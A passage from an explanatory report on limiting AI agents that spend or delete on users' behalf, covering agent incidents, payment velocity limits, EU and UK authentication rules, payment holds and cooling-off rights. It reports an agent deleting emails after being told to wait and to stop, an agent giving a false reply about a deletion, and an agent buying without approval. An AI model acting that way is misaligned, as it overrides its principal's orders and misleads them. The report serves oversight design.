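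A hold on deletions would have helped only if Lemkin had received a notice while he was away, or if the hold had lasted until he returned. The rollback gave him a review window after the deletion, but the agent's false reply nearly persuaded him that the window had closed.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an AI agent that was sorting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that manages email and calendars, and she ran it on a Mac mini desktop computer. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had performed well on a test inbox for weeks. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her main inbox and added, as Tom's Hardware quotes her, "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

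Yue's explanation was context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software often shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room. Her real inbox was much larger than the test one, and the instruction to wait disappeared when the software shortened the session. Reid and colleagues list losing track of a task over longer contexts as a known weakness of language models. A successful trial on a small inbox could not rule out a fault that appeared only with a large one. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Fortune (2026).

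The programmer Simon Willison reproduces her post with a description of her screenshot, including the times of her messages. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02 and, in capitals, to stop again at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one labeled "nuclear option" that was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

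Yue had therefore noticed by 6:00 and knew enough to object a minute later. Stopping the agent took at least two minutes more, plus the time she needed to reach the computer. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete them. The two accounts may be compatible, because the command in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, from which a user can often restore them.

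Speed made this accident worse, since a person deleting an email every ten seconds would have removed about 18 in three minutes. But the loss depended more on how Yue controlled the agent. Her rule about asking first existed only as text the software could drop, and her orders to stop were chat messages that had no effect on the running program. If a button on her phone had ended the program, she could have stopped it at about 6:01. An agent with permission to read and label emails but not delete them could have done the job she asked for. A cap of ten deletions an hour would have saved nearly all the emails even if she had been asleep.

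Knight's staff were in a different position, because they could have disconnected the router but had no rule telling them when to do it.

| Incident | Duration | Number of acts | When a person noticed | What stopped it | What was recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | About 45 minutes | Over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders | At the market open, after 97 unheeded emails | Knight's staff, after a failed fix that made it worse | The exchange cancelled trades in six stocks; Knight lost over $460 million on the rest |
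| Replit, July 2025 | Seconds, by the agent's own message | Commands that erased about 2,400 records | When Lemkin returned to the project | Nothing, as the deletion was complete | The data |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | At least three minutes after Yue noticed | More than 200 emails, by one account | While the agent was still deleting | Yue shut it down at the computer | Unclear |

### Unwanted purchases

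Vanlightly describes another deletion, in which Google's coding agent Gemini CLI erased the files of a user who was only trying it out. Such deletions mainly affect the user's own data, but a purchase also involves a seller, who may refuse to take the goods back.

The OpenAI agent that bought a dozen eggs without asking made only one purchase. The fault was a missing approval step, and the agent would have bought the same eggs if it had worked at a human pace.

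Knight's accident is a better, though imperfect, guide to what a runaway buying agent could do. Knight could sell its unwanted shares on a busy market within a day. A company that receives 10,800 wrong machine parts might need months to return or resell them, and might have to scrap some. However, Knight lost much of its money by pushing up prices with its own orders, which a buyer of ordinary parts at list prices would not normally do.

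### Accidents that nobody reports

These cases cannot show how often agents go wrong. Lemkin was already posting about his project online, and Yue's job made her story attractive to newspapers. Someone who stops an agent after it deletes two emails, then restores them, has little reason to tell anyone. Even Yue's entry in the AI Incident Database rests on a single Business Insider article and was added almost four months after the event.

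Knight had made smaller mistakes before 2012. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data to generate price quotes when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not broadly reconsider its controls against mistaken orders. The SEC describes this loss in its order on the much larger 2012 accident, without which the public might never have learned the details.

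Interviews can uncover some unreported cases. Chicago Fed researchers spoke to more than 30 people across the trading industry and found that out-of-control algorithms were more common than they had expected. Of those interviewed, two of the four clearing firms, two-thirds of the firms that traded on their own account and every exchange had experienced at least one. One firm had two, and the second came from a bug introduced while fixing the first. But the researchers had no count of the algorithms that behaved properly, so their figures do not give a failure rate either.

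The interviews also suggest that fast errors are easier to find than slow ones. One exchange could detect a faulty algorithm that moved prices sharply but not one that built up a position gradually. An AI delegate that overpaid every supplier by 2% could probably go unnoticed for months, as many employee frauds do. Published accident reports may therefore overstate how often speed causes harm.

Successful reviews are just as hard to see, because there is no accident to report when a manager cancels a bad order during a hold. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when AI agents fail. Yue's experience fits that finding, but to measure the problem, companies would have to record how many actions their agents take, how many a person reverses, and how soon.

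## Velocity limits in payment fraud control

Long before AI agents could shop, criminals used software to make payments faster than cardholders could notice them. Banks, payment processors and merchants defend against this with velocity limits, which need no information about what the cardholder wanted. A velocity limit can therefore stop a program within seconds, but it also blocks some honest customers who buy quickly.

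### How a velocity rule works

Every velocity rule groups payments by a shared feature, called a key, such as the card, the customer's account, the device, the internet (IP) address or the merchant. The processor keeps a separate count for each card or address and adds to it when a matching payment arrives. Hyperswitch, software that merchants use to manage payments, can count failed payments by card, IP address or customer. The merchant chooses how many failures trigger a block and how long the block lasts.

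The attribute a velocity limit counts by determines which attacks it can catch. If a thief tries one stolen card 50 times, the count for that card reaches 50. If the thief tries 50 stolen cards once each, every card has a count of one, and only a count by device or IP address reaches 50.

The rule also needs a window, the period that the count covers. *Protect Ecommerce merchants from card testing fraud*, a guide from the payment systems supplier Clover, gives the example of a limit of 20 payments per card per day. With a fixed window that resets at midnight, a thief can make 20 payments at 11:59 p.m. and another 20 two minutes later. A sliding window always covers the previous 24 hours, so the thief would have to wait until the next evening to make more.

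Once the count passes the threshold, the software can decline the payment, ask for stronger proof that the customer is present, hold the payment for review or alert somebody. WPForms, a tool for building website forms, counts payments of $3 or less across the whole site in a sliding window. When there are too many, it blocks all payments of that size for a set time and sends the site's administrator one email, while larger payments continue. An alert without a block would help only if somebody read it in time, and Knight Capital's staff did not read theirs in time.

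### A night of card testing

Many of these rules target card testing. A thief who buys a list of stolen card numbers doesn't know which still work, because some cards have expired and banks have cancelled others. To find out, the thief runs a program that makes a tiny payment with each card. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, explains that criminals then sell the working cards to others, who use them for larger purchases.

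In an example from Paid Memberships Pro, which makes software for membership websites, a program makes 10,000 attempts to charge $1 overnight, or about 21 a minute over eight hours. Stripe blocks most of them but charges roughly $0.02 to screen each one, so by morning the site's owner owes about $200 for an attack that largely failed.

Suby's *Fraud Prevention System*, the documentation of a small payment company, describes limits counted by account and device. They include three declined payments in five minutes, three different cards in one session and two payments of $1 or less. The block lasts 24 hours. A thief with one device could test about two cards a day at $1 each, so the list of 10,000 would take 5,000 days. Opening a new guest session would not help, because the count follows the device.

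The thief could respond by making one computer look like thousands of devices, but a count across the whole site, like the one in WPForms, would still work. With a limit of ten small payments an hour, the thief could test at most ten cards an hour without triggering the block. Testing the whole list would take about six weeks, and banks would cancel many of the cards in that time. But a thief who charged $3.01 would avoid the counter for small payments, and an owner who lowered the limit would sometimes turn away honest supporters giving $2. WPForms also has a counter for failed card payments, which would be more useful against $3.01 charges because most numbers on a stale list fail.

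Cardvera's *Velocity detection alone is a trap*, a vendor's blog post and therefore a weak source, argues that any rule counting a single feature shows the attacker what to change next. Stripe's *Card testing* also warns that attackers vary their techniques so much that simple filters usually aren't enough by themselves. Other processors try to slow attacks instead of detecting them. Payrix, for example, suggests inserting random pauses into card checks, because a program testing thousands of numbers depends on speed.

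Stripe's figures for 2022 are a rare published measurement of velocity limits. During a wave of card testing between February and August, its software blocked more than 20 million attempts a day at the peak. Stripe added dozens of rate limiters, which blocked nearly 40 million card-testing payments that year, equal to only about two days of attempts at the peak. Stripe also built a machine learning model to recognise card testing and cut the time needed to launch an improved model from a day or two to an hour.

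Stripe reports that successful card-testing attacks fell by half, with no rise in the share of honest payments it mistook for fraud. Stripe sells the product, and it does not give that share or separate the effect of the rate limiters from that of the models.

### Counters that only a person can reset

The European Union has written velocity limits into law. Payment firms there must normally apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets firms skip this check for small payments until their total reaches a set limit.

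An online payment can go through without authentication if it is for €30 or less and the customer's earlier online payments since the last authentication total no more than €100. Instead of capping the total, the firm can allow up to five earlier payments. The equivalent limits for contactless payments in shops are €50 for each payment, and €150 or five payments in a row. These are exemptions, and a bank may always ask for authentication sooner.

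The online counter covers only earlier payments, so the payment that takes the total over the limit still goes through. A customer could make four payments of €25 and then one of €30, for a total of €130. If the bank counts payments instead of adding up their amounts, the customer could make six payments of €30, for a total of €180. The table shows the most that each rule's wording allows before the customer has to authenticate.

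| Rule | Largest single payment | Limit since last authentication | Most the payer can spend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, online | €30 | €100 or five earlier payments | €130 or €180 |
| EU, contactless | €50 | €150 in earlier payments, or five in a row | €200 or €250 |
| UK, online | £25 | £85 or five earlier payments | £110 or £150 |
| UK, contactless, before 19 March 2026 | £100 | £300 in earlier payments, or five in a row | £400 or £500 |

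The British online limits come from *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021), published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment firms in Britain. The FCA changed only the contactless rule in its *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025). Since 19 March 2026, a firm has been able to skip authentication for any contactless payment that it identifies as low risk. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that a significant rise in fraud could indicate that a firm is using the exemption too widely. According to the industry body UK Finance, most customers did not see an immediate change from the existing limits of £100 per payment and a PIN request after no more than £300 of spending. The FCA also encourages firms to let customers choose their own limits or turn contactless off (*Greater flexibility to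 be given for setting future contactless limits*).

The EU may also replace its fixed numbers. Under the compromise text of a new Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026), the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, would draft new exemptions within a year of the law taking effect. The exemptions could depend on the risk of fraud, the amount, how often the payment recurs or the channel. Firms would have to monitor each payment before carrying it out, and refund the payer if they could not show that they had. Customers would have to authenticate to raise a spending limit online, which would prevent a delegate from quietly raising its own. The Council adopted its position on 29 October, but the regulation is not yet law.

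The European counters are a useful model for AI delegates because time alone does not reset them. Suppose a delegate that buys €20 parts malfunctions at 6 p.m. on a Friday and keeps buying until 9 a.m. on Monday. With Clover's limit of 20 payments a day and a reset at midnight, it could make 80 payments over the four calendar days, worth €1,600. A sliding window would cut this to 60 payments, worth €1,200. Under the EU's online rules, it could make six payments, worth €120, and would then have to wait for a person, even if nobody came back for a month.

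The EU counter limits how much a delegate can do between one human check and the next. It resembles a credential that expires after a fixed number of operations, except that the user has to be present to renew it. A token bucket, by contrast, refills over time even if the principal is asleep.

However, a user can authenticate a payment without reviewing the ones before it. The regulation requires the payer to be aware of the amount and recipient of the payment they are authenticating, but the screen need not mention earlier payments. A user who approves the delegate's seventh purchase with a fingerprint resets the counter, even if they never looked at the first six. A counter for delegates would work better if the user had to see a list of everything bought since the last reset. It would fail if the delegate could reset it, and a delegate with access to its user's passwords and text messages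 might be able to complete some forms of authentication by itself.

The choice between limiting the total value of payments and limiting their number also matters more for software. An agent that pays two cents for each piece of data could make about 5,000 payments before reaching the €100 limit, but only six under the limit on number. Six would be too few to be useful if the agent was working properly, and 5,000 purchases of the wrong data would still cost only €100, so a limit on value is probably better for very small payments. For purchases close to €30, the value limit is also slightly stricter.

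Another problem is which payments to count. One bank asked the EBA whether the limits apply to the account as a whole or separately to each person authorised to use it, and whether card payments and transfers should count together. If a user had ten delegates, each with its own €100 counter, the delegates could together spend up to €1,300 before anyone had to authenticate.

EU law also lets one approval cover several payments. A payer can authenticate a batch once, as long as the authentication code applies to the total amount and the specified recipients. Changing either invalidates the code. This would suit a company paying 40 known suppliers on Friday. It suits an AI agent searching for a cheap holiday less well, because the user approves a budget before anyone knows which hotel will receive the money.

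A delegate might avoid the counters in two other ways. Companies can use dedicated corporate payment systems without strong customer authentication if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure, so a company's purchasing agent might never meet a €100 limit. For consumers, a merchant might try to label a delegate's purchase as merchant-initiated, like a subscription renewal, since the new regulation would exempt such payments. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, explains that this would fail under the Council's text because the exemption covers only payments that the payee starts without the payer's involvement, and a customer who asks an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. A customer could still give the merchant itself a standing permission to charge them, but would normally have to authenticate when setting it up online. Software that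 requests an authentication check can mark a payment as an agent's purchase, but Berryman notes that the mark records only what the requester says.

### Fraud caught and customers refused

Some card fraud remains after banks and merchants have applied all these controls. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, about 17 million of the 111 billion payments made in 2024 with cards from the European Economic Area were fraudulent, or about one in 6,500. Remote payments, such as those made online, accounted for 18% of card payments but about 83% of card fraud.

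The EBA and ECB suggest that thieves make many small payments partly to avoid detection and authentication. The evidence is indirect. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, about twice the average card payment of €36. Because the average was €76, payments within the €30 limit of the online low-value exemption can account for at most about 40% of the money stolen. Most of the loss therefore came from larger payments, even if thieves used many small ones to find out which cards worked.

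Authentication seems to reduce card fraud. Card payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it, and the fraud rate was about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where authentication may not be required, than for domestic payments. Authentication may not explain the whole gap, because payments abroad differ from domestic ones in other ways. Bank transfers with strong authentication had higher fraud rates than those without it, probably because banks ask for authentication more often when a transfer is large or risky.

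These statistics don't count honest payments that banks refused, and fraud is so rare that even an accurate rule can refuse many of them. Suppose a rule stops half of all fraudulent card payments and wrongly declines one honest payment in a thousand. Out of a million payments, about 154 are fraudulent, so the rule stops 77 frauds and declines about 1,000 honest payments, or 13 for every fraud it stops. Among remote card payments, where 680 in a million are fraudulent, it declines about three honest payments for each fraud it stops.

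Firms can improve these odds by applying strict limits only to suspicious groups of payments, such as a burst of $1 charges from one device. They can also ask for authentication instead of declining, which delays an honest customer by a few seconds but still lets the purchase go through. A business that issues cards through Stripe can see the number and share of payments that each of its rules has blocked (Stripe's *Issuing authorization rules*). A high share could mean that the rule is catching a thief or turning away good customers, so somebody still has to check which blocked payments were honest.

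### Honest delegates that look like thieves

Stripe's *What is card testing fraud?* lists several signs of card testing, including a series of small payments in quick succession and many card numbers used from one device or IP address. A company whose AI delegates shop for thousands of people from the same data centre can produce both patterns.

Suppose such a company places 300 orders in an hour at one shop, each with a different customer's card. Two per cent of the cards fail for ordinary reasons, such as an expired card or a low balance. If the shop blocks an IP address after three failed payments, the block will start at around the 150th order and the shop will refuse the rest, even though all 300 customers were honest and none did anything unusual.

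Other defences try to detect automation directly. Suby scores mouse movements and typing rhythm, and a delegate that places orders through an API produces neither. Payrix and Stripe recommend CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block software (Stripe's *How do I prevent card testing attacks?*). These defences made sense when almost all software that tried to pay was malicious, but a shop that wants orders from delegates has to let some software through.

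Some delegates make much larger purchases than card testers do. In the talk *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, the payments commentator Birch (2026) reports that Meta put the average purchase through its Muse agent at over $200. An order of that size does not resemble a $1 card test, although it would be far too large for the European low-value exemption. False alarms are more likely with delegates that buy data or software services for a few cents at a time.

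### Thresholds that assume human habits

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) make a broader version of this point in *Beyond the Sum*. They describe how digital systems are designed for users who need rest, act at human speed and make decisions through interfaces built for people, and they worry that such systems hold agents back. But a threshold that fits human habits also protects principals, because it stops a runaway delegate as readily as a thief. If the repair company's delegate had used one card with Clover's limit of 20 payments a day, it could have placed 20 unauthorised orders of $240 before midnight and 20 more by morning. The company would have faced $9,600 of unwanted orders instead of $120,000.

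A velocity limit has to leave room for the delegate's normal work. If the delegate places 300 orders a day, anyone who steals the card can also make 300 payments a day without exceeding the limit.

Banks can instead compare each payment with the customer's own history. EU rules already require payment firms to monitor payments using factors typical of the individual customer, and one exemption from authentication is available only if the firm finds no abnormal spending pattern. An AI agent that buys parts at 3 a.m. will look abnormal in its first week and ordinary by its tenth. This would reduce false declines, but the bank would also come to treat heavy automatic buying at night as normal. If the agent later began ordering from the wrong supplier at its usual rate, its payments would still match the customer's history.

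Visa has urged merchants to move beyond static rules for purchases by AI agents and use systems that adapt in real time. These systems may be better at telling authorized agents from thieves, but like static rules, they have difficulty catching an authorized agent that has misunderstood its user, because the mistaken order can come from the right device, with the right card, at the usual hour.

### The wrong purchase at normal speed

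A rule based on the number and value of payments cannot stop a wrong purchase that is neither frequent nor expensive. The OpenAI agent that bought eggs without asking made one small payment, so no ordinary velocity limit would have applied. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives a similar example for companies, in which a company approves a renewal with a named supplier and its agent finds a cheaper offer from a different seller. The purchase passes the card limit, but nobody approved the seller.

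Companies also tend to reserve their strongest checks for large payments. In a study that PYMNTS cites, 61% of firms used real-time identity checks only for high-value or high-risk payments. An AI agent that makes many small, plausible mistakes would therefore receive the least scrutiny. A $4 overcharge on a $40 part, repeated across 300 orders a day, would cost a company $1,200 daily, and every payment would look ordinary.

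Criminals can exploit AI agents without sending payments quickly. Visa describes fake shops that offer very low prices and are convincing enough to pass automated checks. An agent looking for the best deal buys from the shop with its user's stored payment details, which the criminals then use elsewhere. The first payment is a single purchase at a reasonable price, so it would not trigger a velocity rule. A later burst of fraudulent payments might, but only after the criminals have the details.

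In November 2025, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported Visa's finding that malicious payments started by bots had risen 25% worldwide and 40% in the United States in six months. Visa sells fraud protection, and the figures don't show how many of the bots targeted AI delegates. But the rise gives merchants a reason to keep their defences against automation while legitimate automation is also increasing.

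### What card networks and processors are changing

Card networks began to address the problem in 2025 by making it possible to identify a delegate. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants verify the credentials of trusted agents without completely rebuilding their systems, according to CardRates, a consumer finance site. Mastercard introduced a similar programme for merchants, the Agent Pay Acceptance Framework (CardRates).

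Visa also replaces the card number with a digital token that only an authorised agent can use. A velocity rule could then count orders by agent. In the example of 300 orders from one data centre, a shop that recognised each customer's agent would count one order from each of 300 agents, instead of 300 orders from one address. The shop could keep a strict limit on unidentified software and set a higher one for known agents.

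Identification helps much less when a genuine delegate goes wrong, because its token remains valid even if an attacker tricks it with hidden instructions or it misreads a request. Users of Visa's system can also set rules for a purchase, such as a particular pair of shoes for no more than $100, and Visa says its network checks each agent's purchase against them in real time. Checking the item as well as the price could catch a mistake that a spending limit would miss, at least when the user has specified the item.

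Processors have moved in the same direction. Worldpay already identifies payments made by agents and expects risk scoring of these payments to become more important as shopping by agents grows. Visa and the internet security company Akamai combine Visa's payment rules with software that detects bots and analyses behaviour on a merchant's website (Credit Strategy). None of these firms has published how many legitimate agents its system still refuses or how many mistaken purchases it stops.

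By late 2026, EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, was also developing a way for banks and merchants to see what a consumer had authorised an agent to do (PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026)). The FCA was planning a framework to cover agents' identity, their delegated authority and who is accountable for what they do (PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026)).

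With that information, a bank could decline the cheaper offer from the unapproved seller even though it was within the card limit, but only if the company had recorded that it had approved a particular supplier. If the instruction was only to renew the service for under $500, the bank would have no reason to refuse.

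## Deliberate delays: holds on payments and cooling-off rights

A velocity limit refuses or questions a payment as it arrives, whereas a hold gives the customer time to cancel it. Several countries have added delays back to instant payments, mostly to fight authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal persuades people to send the money themselves. The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) explains that this fraud is hard to stop because the victim authenticates the payment personally, and the money can be out of reach before the victim realises. An AI delegate's mistaken payment raises a similar problem, since the bank receives a properly authenticated instruction. Holds on payments are therefore the closest thing to a large trial of delay, although regulators designed them for people whom criminals had deceived.

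### Britain: up to four business days

A British bank normally has until the end of the next business day to credit the recipient, though most transfers now take seconds. Since 30 October 2024 it has been able to take up to 72 hours longer, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the new regulations. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) puts the maximum delay at four business days. The bank may use the extra time only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day and delay no longer than necessary, according to *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a summary on the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow.

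The FCA requires an objective factual basis for the suspicion. If a customer who rarely sends more than £500 suddenly transfers £9,000 to a stranger, the bank has reason to ask questions but not yet to hold the payment. If the customer answers that a police officer phoned and told them to move their savings, the bank has grounds for a hold. It can use the delay to contact the police or talk the customer out of paying. Firms told the FCA that persuasion can matter more than refusal, because a victim who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another bank.

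This power would not cover most mistakes by AI delegates. If a delegate misreads an invoice and sends £9,000 to the wrong supplier, nobody has been dishonest. The bank could, however, hold the payment if it suspected that a criminal had tricked the delegate.

APP losses rose to £576.4 million in 2025, the first full year of the new power and the highest total since 2021. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* gives the increase as 19%, which implies a 2024 total of about £484 million. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* put 2024 losses at over £450 million, with the number of cases down 20%, so the industry seems to have revised the earlier figure upwards. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) notes that its data are subject to such corrections. Comparing the totals as first published would put the rise at about 28%.

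The increase does not show that the holds failed. On 7 October 2024, three weeks before the holds began, banks became responsible for reimbursing many victims of APP fraud. People who expect a refund have more reason to report a loss. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counted about 438,300 claims in the year to March 2026, of which 301,500 were in scope for reimbursement. Criminals may also have attempted more scams. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, reported a 62% rise in attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions.

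Losses from impersonation scams, false invoices and criminals posing as chief executives fell to record lows, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. UK Finance credits the falls to spending on prevention and customer education. The totals don't separate payments that banks held from those they let through, so they don't show whether holds contributed. Holds might be expected to produce this pattern, since they should work better against a caller who needs the victim to pay immediately than against someone who has spent months winning the victim's trust.

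### Brazil: a night limit and a block on the recipient

Brazil's central bank launched the instant payment system Pix in November 2020. Within a year, criminals were using its speed to scam victims into transferring large sums, according to Jornal do Tocantins' *Banco Central divulga limite de movimentação no Pix*, and the banks asked for new restrictions. Since October 2021, a central bank resolution has limited transfers between individuals to R$1,000 per account, per payment scheme, between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m.

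A limit like this is useful only if a criminal cannot raise it on the spot. According to BC Notícias, when a customer asks online for a higher limit, the bank must wait 24 to 48 hours before applying it. A robber who makes someone unlock a phone at 11 p.m. would have to wait until at least 11 p.m. the next day for a higher limit. The same delay would restrain an AI delegate that had access to its user's banking app and tried to raise its own limit. Delaying changes to the limit instead of payments inconveniences honest customers very little, since they seldom change their limits in a hurry.

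Brazil also added a delay after the money arrives. From 16 November 2021, a bank that suspected fraud could block money received through Pix in an individual's account for up to 72 hours. The central bank, quoted in Mercado&Consumo, said a more thorough analysis would make victims more likely to get their money back. The bank has to tell the recipient about the block. In 2025 the central bank extended the measure to all accounts, including those of companies (Banco Central do Brasil, 2025).

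A return mechanism also covers payments that the victim's bank reports later. Under this mechanism, described in the Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto do BC 105 2025* (2025), the recipient's bank must immediately block the money still available in the account. The victim needs to notice quickly, because there is nothing to block once the thief has moved the money.

Comparing fraud before and after the night limit cannot isolate the limit's effect. Pix was only 11 months old when the limit began, and fraud would probably have grown as more people used the system. The precautionary block followed six weeks later. In 2024 the central bank capped payments from devices that a customer had not registered at R$200 each and R$1,000 a day, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *BC faz ajustes nas regras do Pix* (2024). In 2025 it let banks base limits entirely on each customer's risk and behaviour. Any change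 in fraud could be due to one of these measures or several together.

### Singapore: a day's wait when an account drains

Singapore's delays follow events that often precede a theft. According to the Reserve Bank of India, banks in Singapore must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours when a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important credentials or pays a new recipient for the first time. Banks can suspend or limit outgoing payments during that period.

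A newer rule depends on how fast money leaves the account. *Banks and telcos to be accountable to victims of scams* (Tham, 2024) reported that the Monetary Authority of Singapore would require banks to block or hold suspicious payments that rapidly drained an account. *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (Association of Banks in Singapore, 2025) sets out how seven major banks apply the rule to accounts with at least S$50,000. When a digital payment would bring withdrawals over the past 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank holds it for 24 hours or rejects it, along with every later payment that the rule covers. If a customer with S$60,000 sends S$20,000 in the morning and S$15,000 in the afternoon, the bank will hold or reject the second payment.

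The customer hears about the hold immediately and can cancel the payment. If they do nothing, the money goes out after 24 hours. Customers who need the payment sooner can verify it at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. Regular standing instructions and bill payments to recognised organisations are exempt.

This trigger, unlike the British power, is partly arithmetic, so it might catch an honest delegate that was overspending. Suppose a person's delegate made 500 transfers of S$240 in one night from an account holding S$150,000. The first 312, worth S$74,880, would go through. The next would take the total past half the balance, so the bank would stop the remaining 188.

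The fraud figures the banks gave when they announced the rule are from before it took effect. In the first half of 2025, scam cases fell by 26% and losses by 12.6% compared with a year earlier, and the Association of Banks in Singapore credits the major banks' measures with averting S$78 million of losses in the first seven months of the year. Part of any further fall after October might be a continuation of that trend. The banks were also introducing app notifications to confirm that a call really came from the bank, and a framework for sharing certain scam losses had taken shape the year before.

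### India: a one-hour delay, proposed and apparently dropped

In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India proposed a one-hour delay on transfers of ₹10,000 or more to the accounts of individuals and small unincorporated businesses. The payer could cancel for any reason during the hour. Payments to merchants would be exempt, partly because card and other payment networks already offer chargebacks.

Reported digital payment fraud grew from 260,000 cases worth ₹5.5 billion in 2021 to 2.4 million cases worth ₹228 billion in 2024. In 2025 cases rose to 2.8 million, but their total value barely changed, at ₹229 billion. If the delay had begun in 2026, its supporters could easily have credited it with a levelling-off in value that had already started.

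The ₹10,000 threshold was a sensible compromise. Transactions above it made up about 45% of reported cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so exempting smaller ones would leave very little of the loss uncovered. The weak point was an exception for urgent payments, which let payers avoid the wait by approving a particular payment or recipient in advance. The Reserve Bank of India acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade victims to do this. Singapore closed this gap, though its approach is less convenient. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025), customers cannot approve transfers or recipients in advance to avoid a hold.

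The Indian delay now seems unlikely to go ahead. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reported on 23 November that the central bank had dropped it. Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) still listed delayed credit among the options a week later, but neither of two detailed accounts of the November draft mentions a general delay.

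Under the draft, customers could name a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount they set. According to IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026), the bank would tell this person the amount and the recipient, and would reject the transfer if no approval came within an hour. The approval requirement would not cover merchant payments, recurring payments or transfers through UPI, India's widely used instant payment system. Customers could also press a "stop switch" to block future payments from their accounts, but payments under existing recurring mandates would continue. A delegate with such a mandate could therefore keep spending after its user pressed the switch.

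The public can comment until 14 December, and most of the rules would take effect in July 2027 (MK, *RBI draft*). Other changes in the same year would make the rules' effect hard to isolate. In June the central bank extended customers' protection from liability for fraud. In September it proposed temporary holds on money in accounts that banks suspect of passing on stolen funds, and account holders would have 20 days to explain (Business Standard, *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts*, 2026).

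The Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) argues that customer controls are not enough when criminals manipulate the customer. In a "digital arrest", criminals pose as police and keep a frightened victim on a call until the money arrives. Indians reported over 21,900 such cases between January and August. A victim who believes the police are watching is unlikely to press a stop switch. The editorial calls for banks to detect unusual payments themselves and compensate victims when they fail to.

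### The right to take a purchase back

A scam victim needs a hold, which delays the payment before the money moves, because a criminal will ignore a request for a refund. A cooling-off right applies after the purchase and suits customers of an established shop, which will normally obey the law on refunds. These customers can have the goods at once and still change their minds.

The US Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers until midnight of the third business day after the sale to cancel many door-to-door purchases. It covers sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more at temporary places such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. The rule is meant to address pressure from doorstep salespeople. It does not apply to purchases made entirely online, by post or by phone, so it does not protect an American whose AI agent buys from a website.

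The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive is much more useful to such a buyer. Consumers can withdraw from most online and other distance contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts on delivery for goods and on the day of the contract for services. If the trader doesn't tell the consumer about this right, the period can run for a further 12 months. The trader refunds the price and standard delivery, and the buyer usually pays to return any goods.

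This right should also cover purchases by a consumer's delegate, because it belongs to the consumer who is party to the contract, who doesn't have to show that anyone made a mistake. In the earlier example of an assistant that orders 100 mugs instead of one, a European buyer could return 99 or all 100 without arguing over whose error it was, provided the seller had not made them to order. The right would not help with the wrong holiday booking, because the directive excludes accommodation and leisure services booked for specific dates. It also would not help the repair company with its 500 orders, because it covers only consumers.

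Few people seem to use their cooling-off rights. Jeff Sovern, an American law professor, surveyed businesses that have to offer them and reported in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) that buyers rarely cancelled. He calls the written notices "illusory consumer protection" in his subtitle. The evidence comes from sellers, who may not keep careful records and have some reason to describe their customers as satisfied. A low cancellation rate could also mean that most buyers were satisfied, or that sellers behaved better because customers could cancel. But the survey gives little reason to expect that a principal with three days to cancel a delegate's purchase will use that time to check it.

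### Whether waiting changes a decision

Banks expect some customers to think more clearly after a break. The Association of Banks in Singapore calls its 24-hour hold a "cognitive break" for scam victims. Economists have tested the effect of a delay in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. People often reject a small share, apparently because they find it insulting, although accepting would leave them with more money.

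Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, made some players wait around ten minutes before responding to an offer. Players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers without the delay and 60 to 80% with it.

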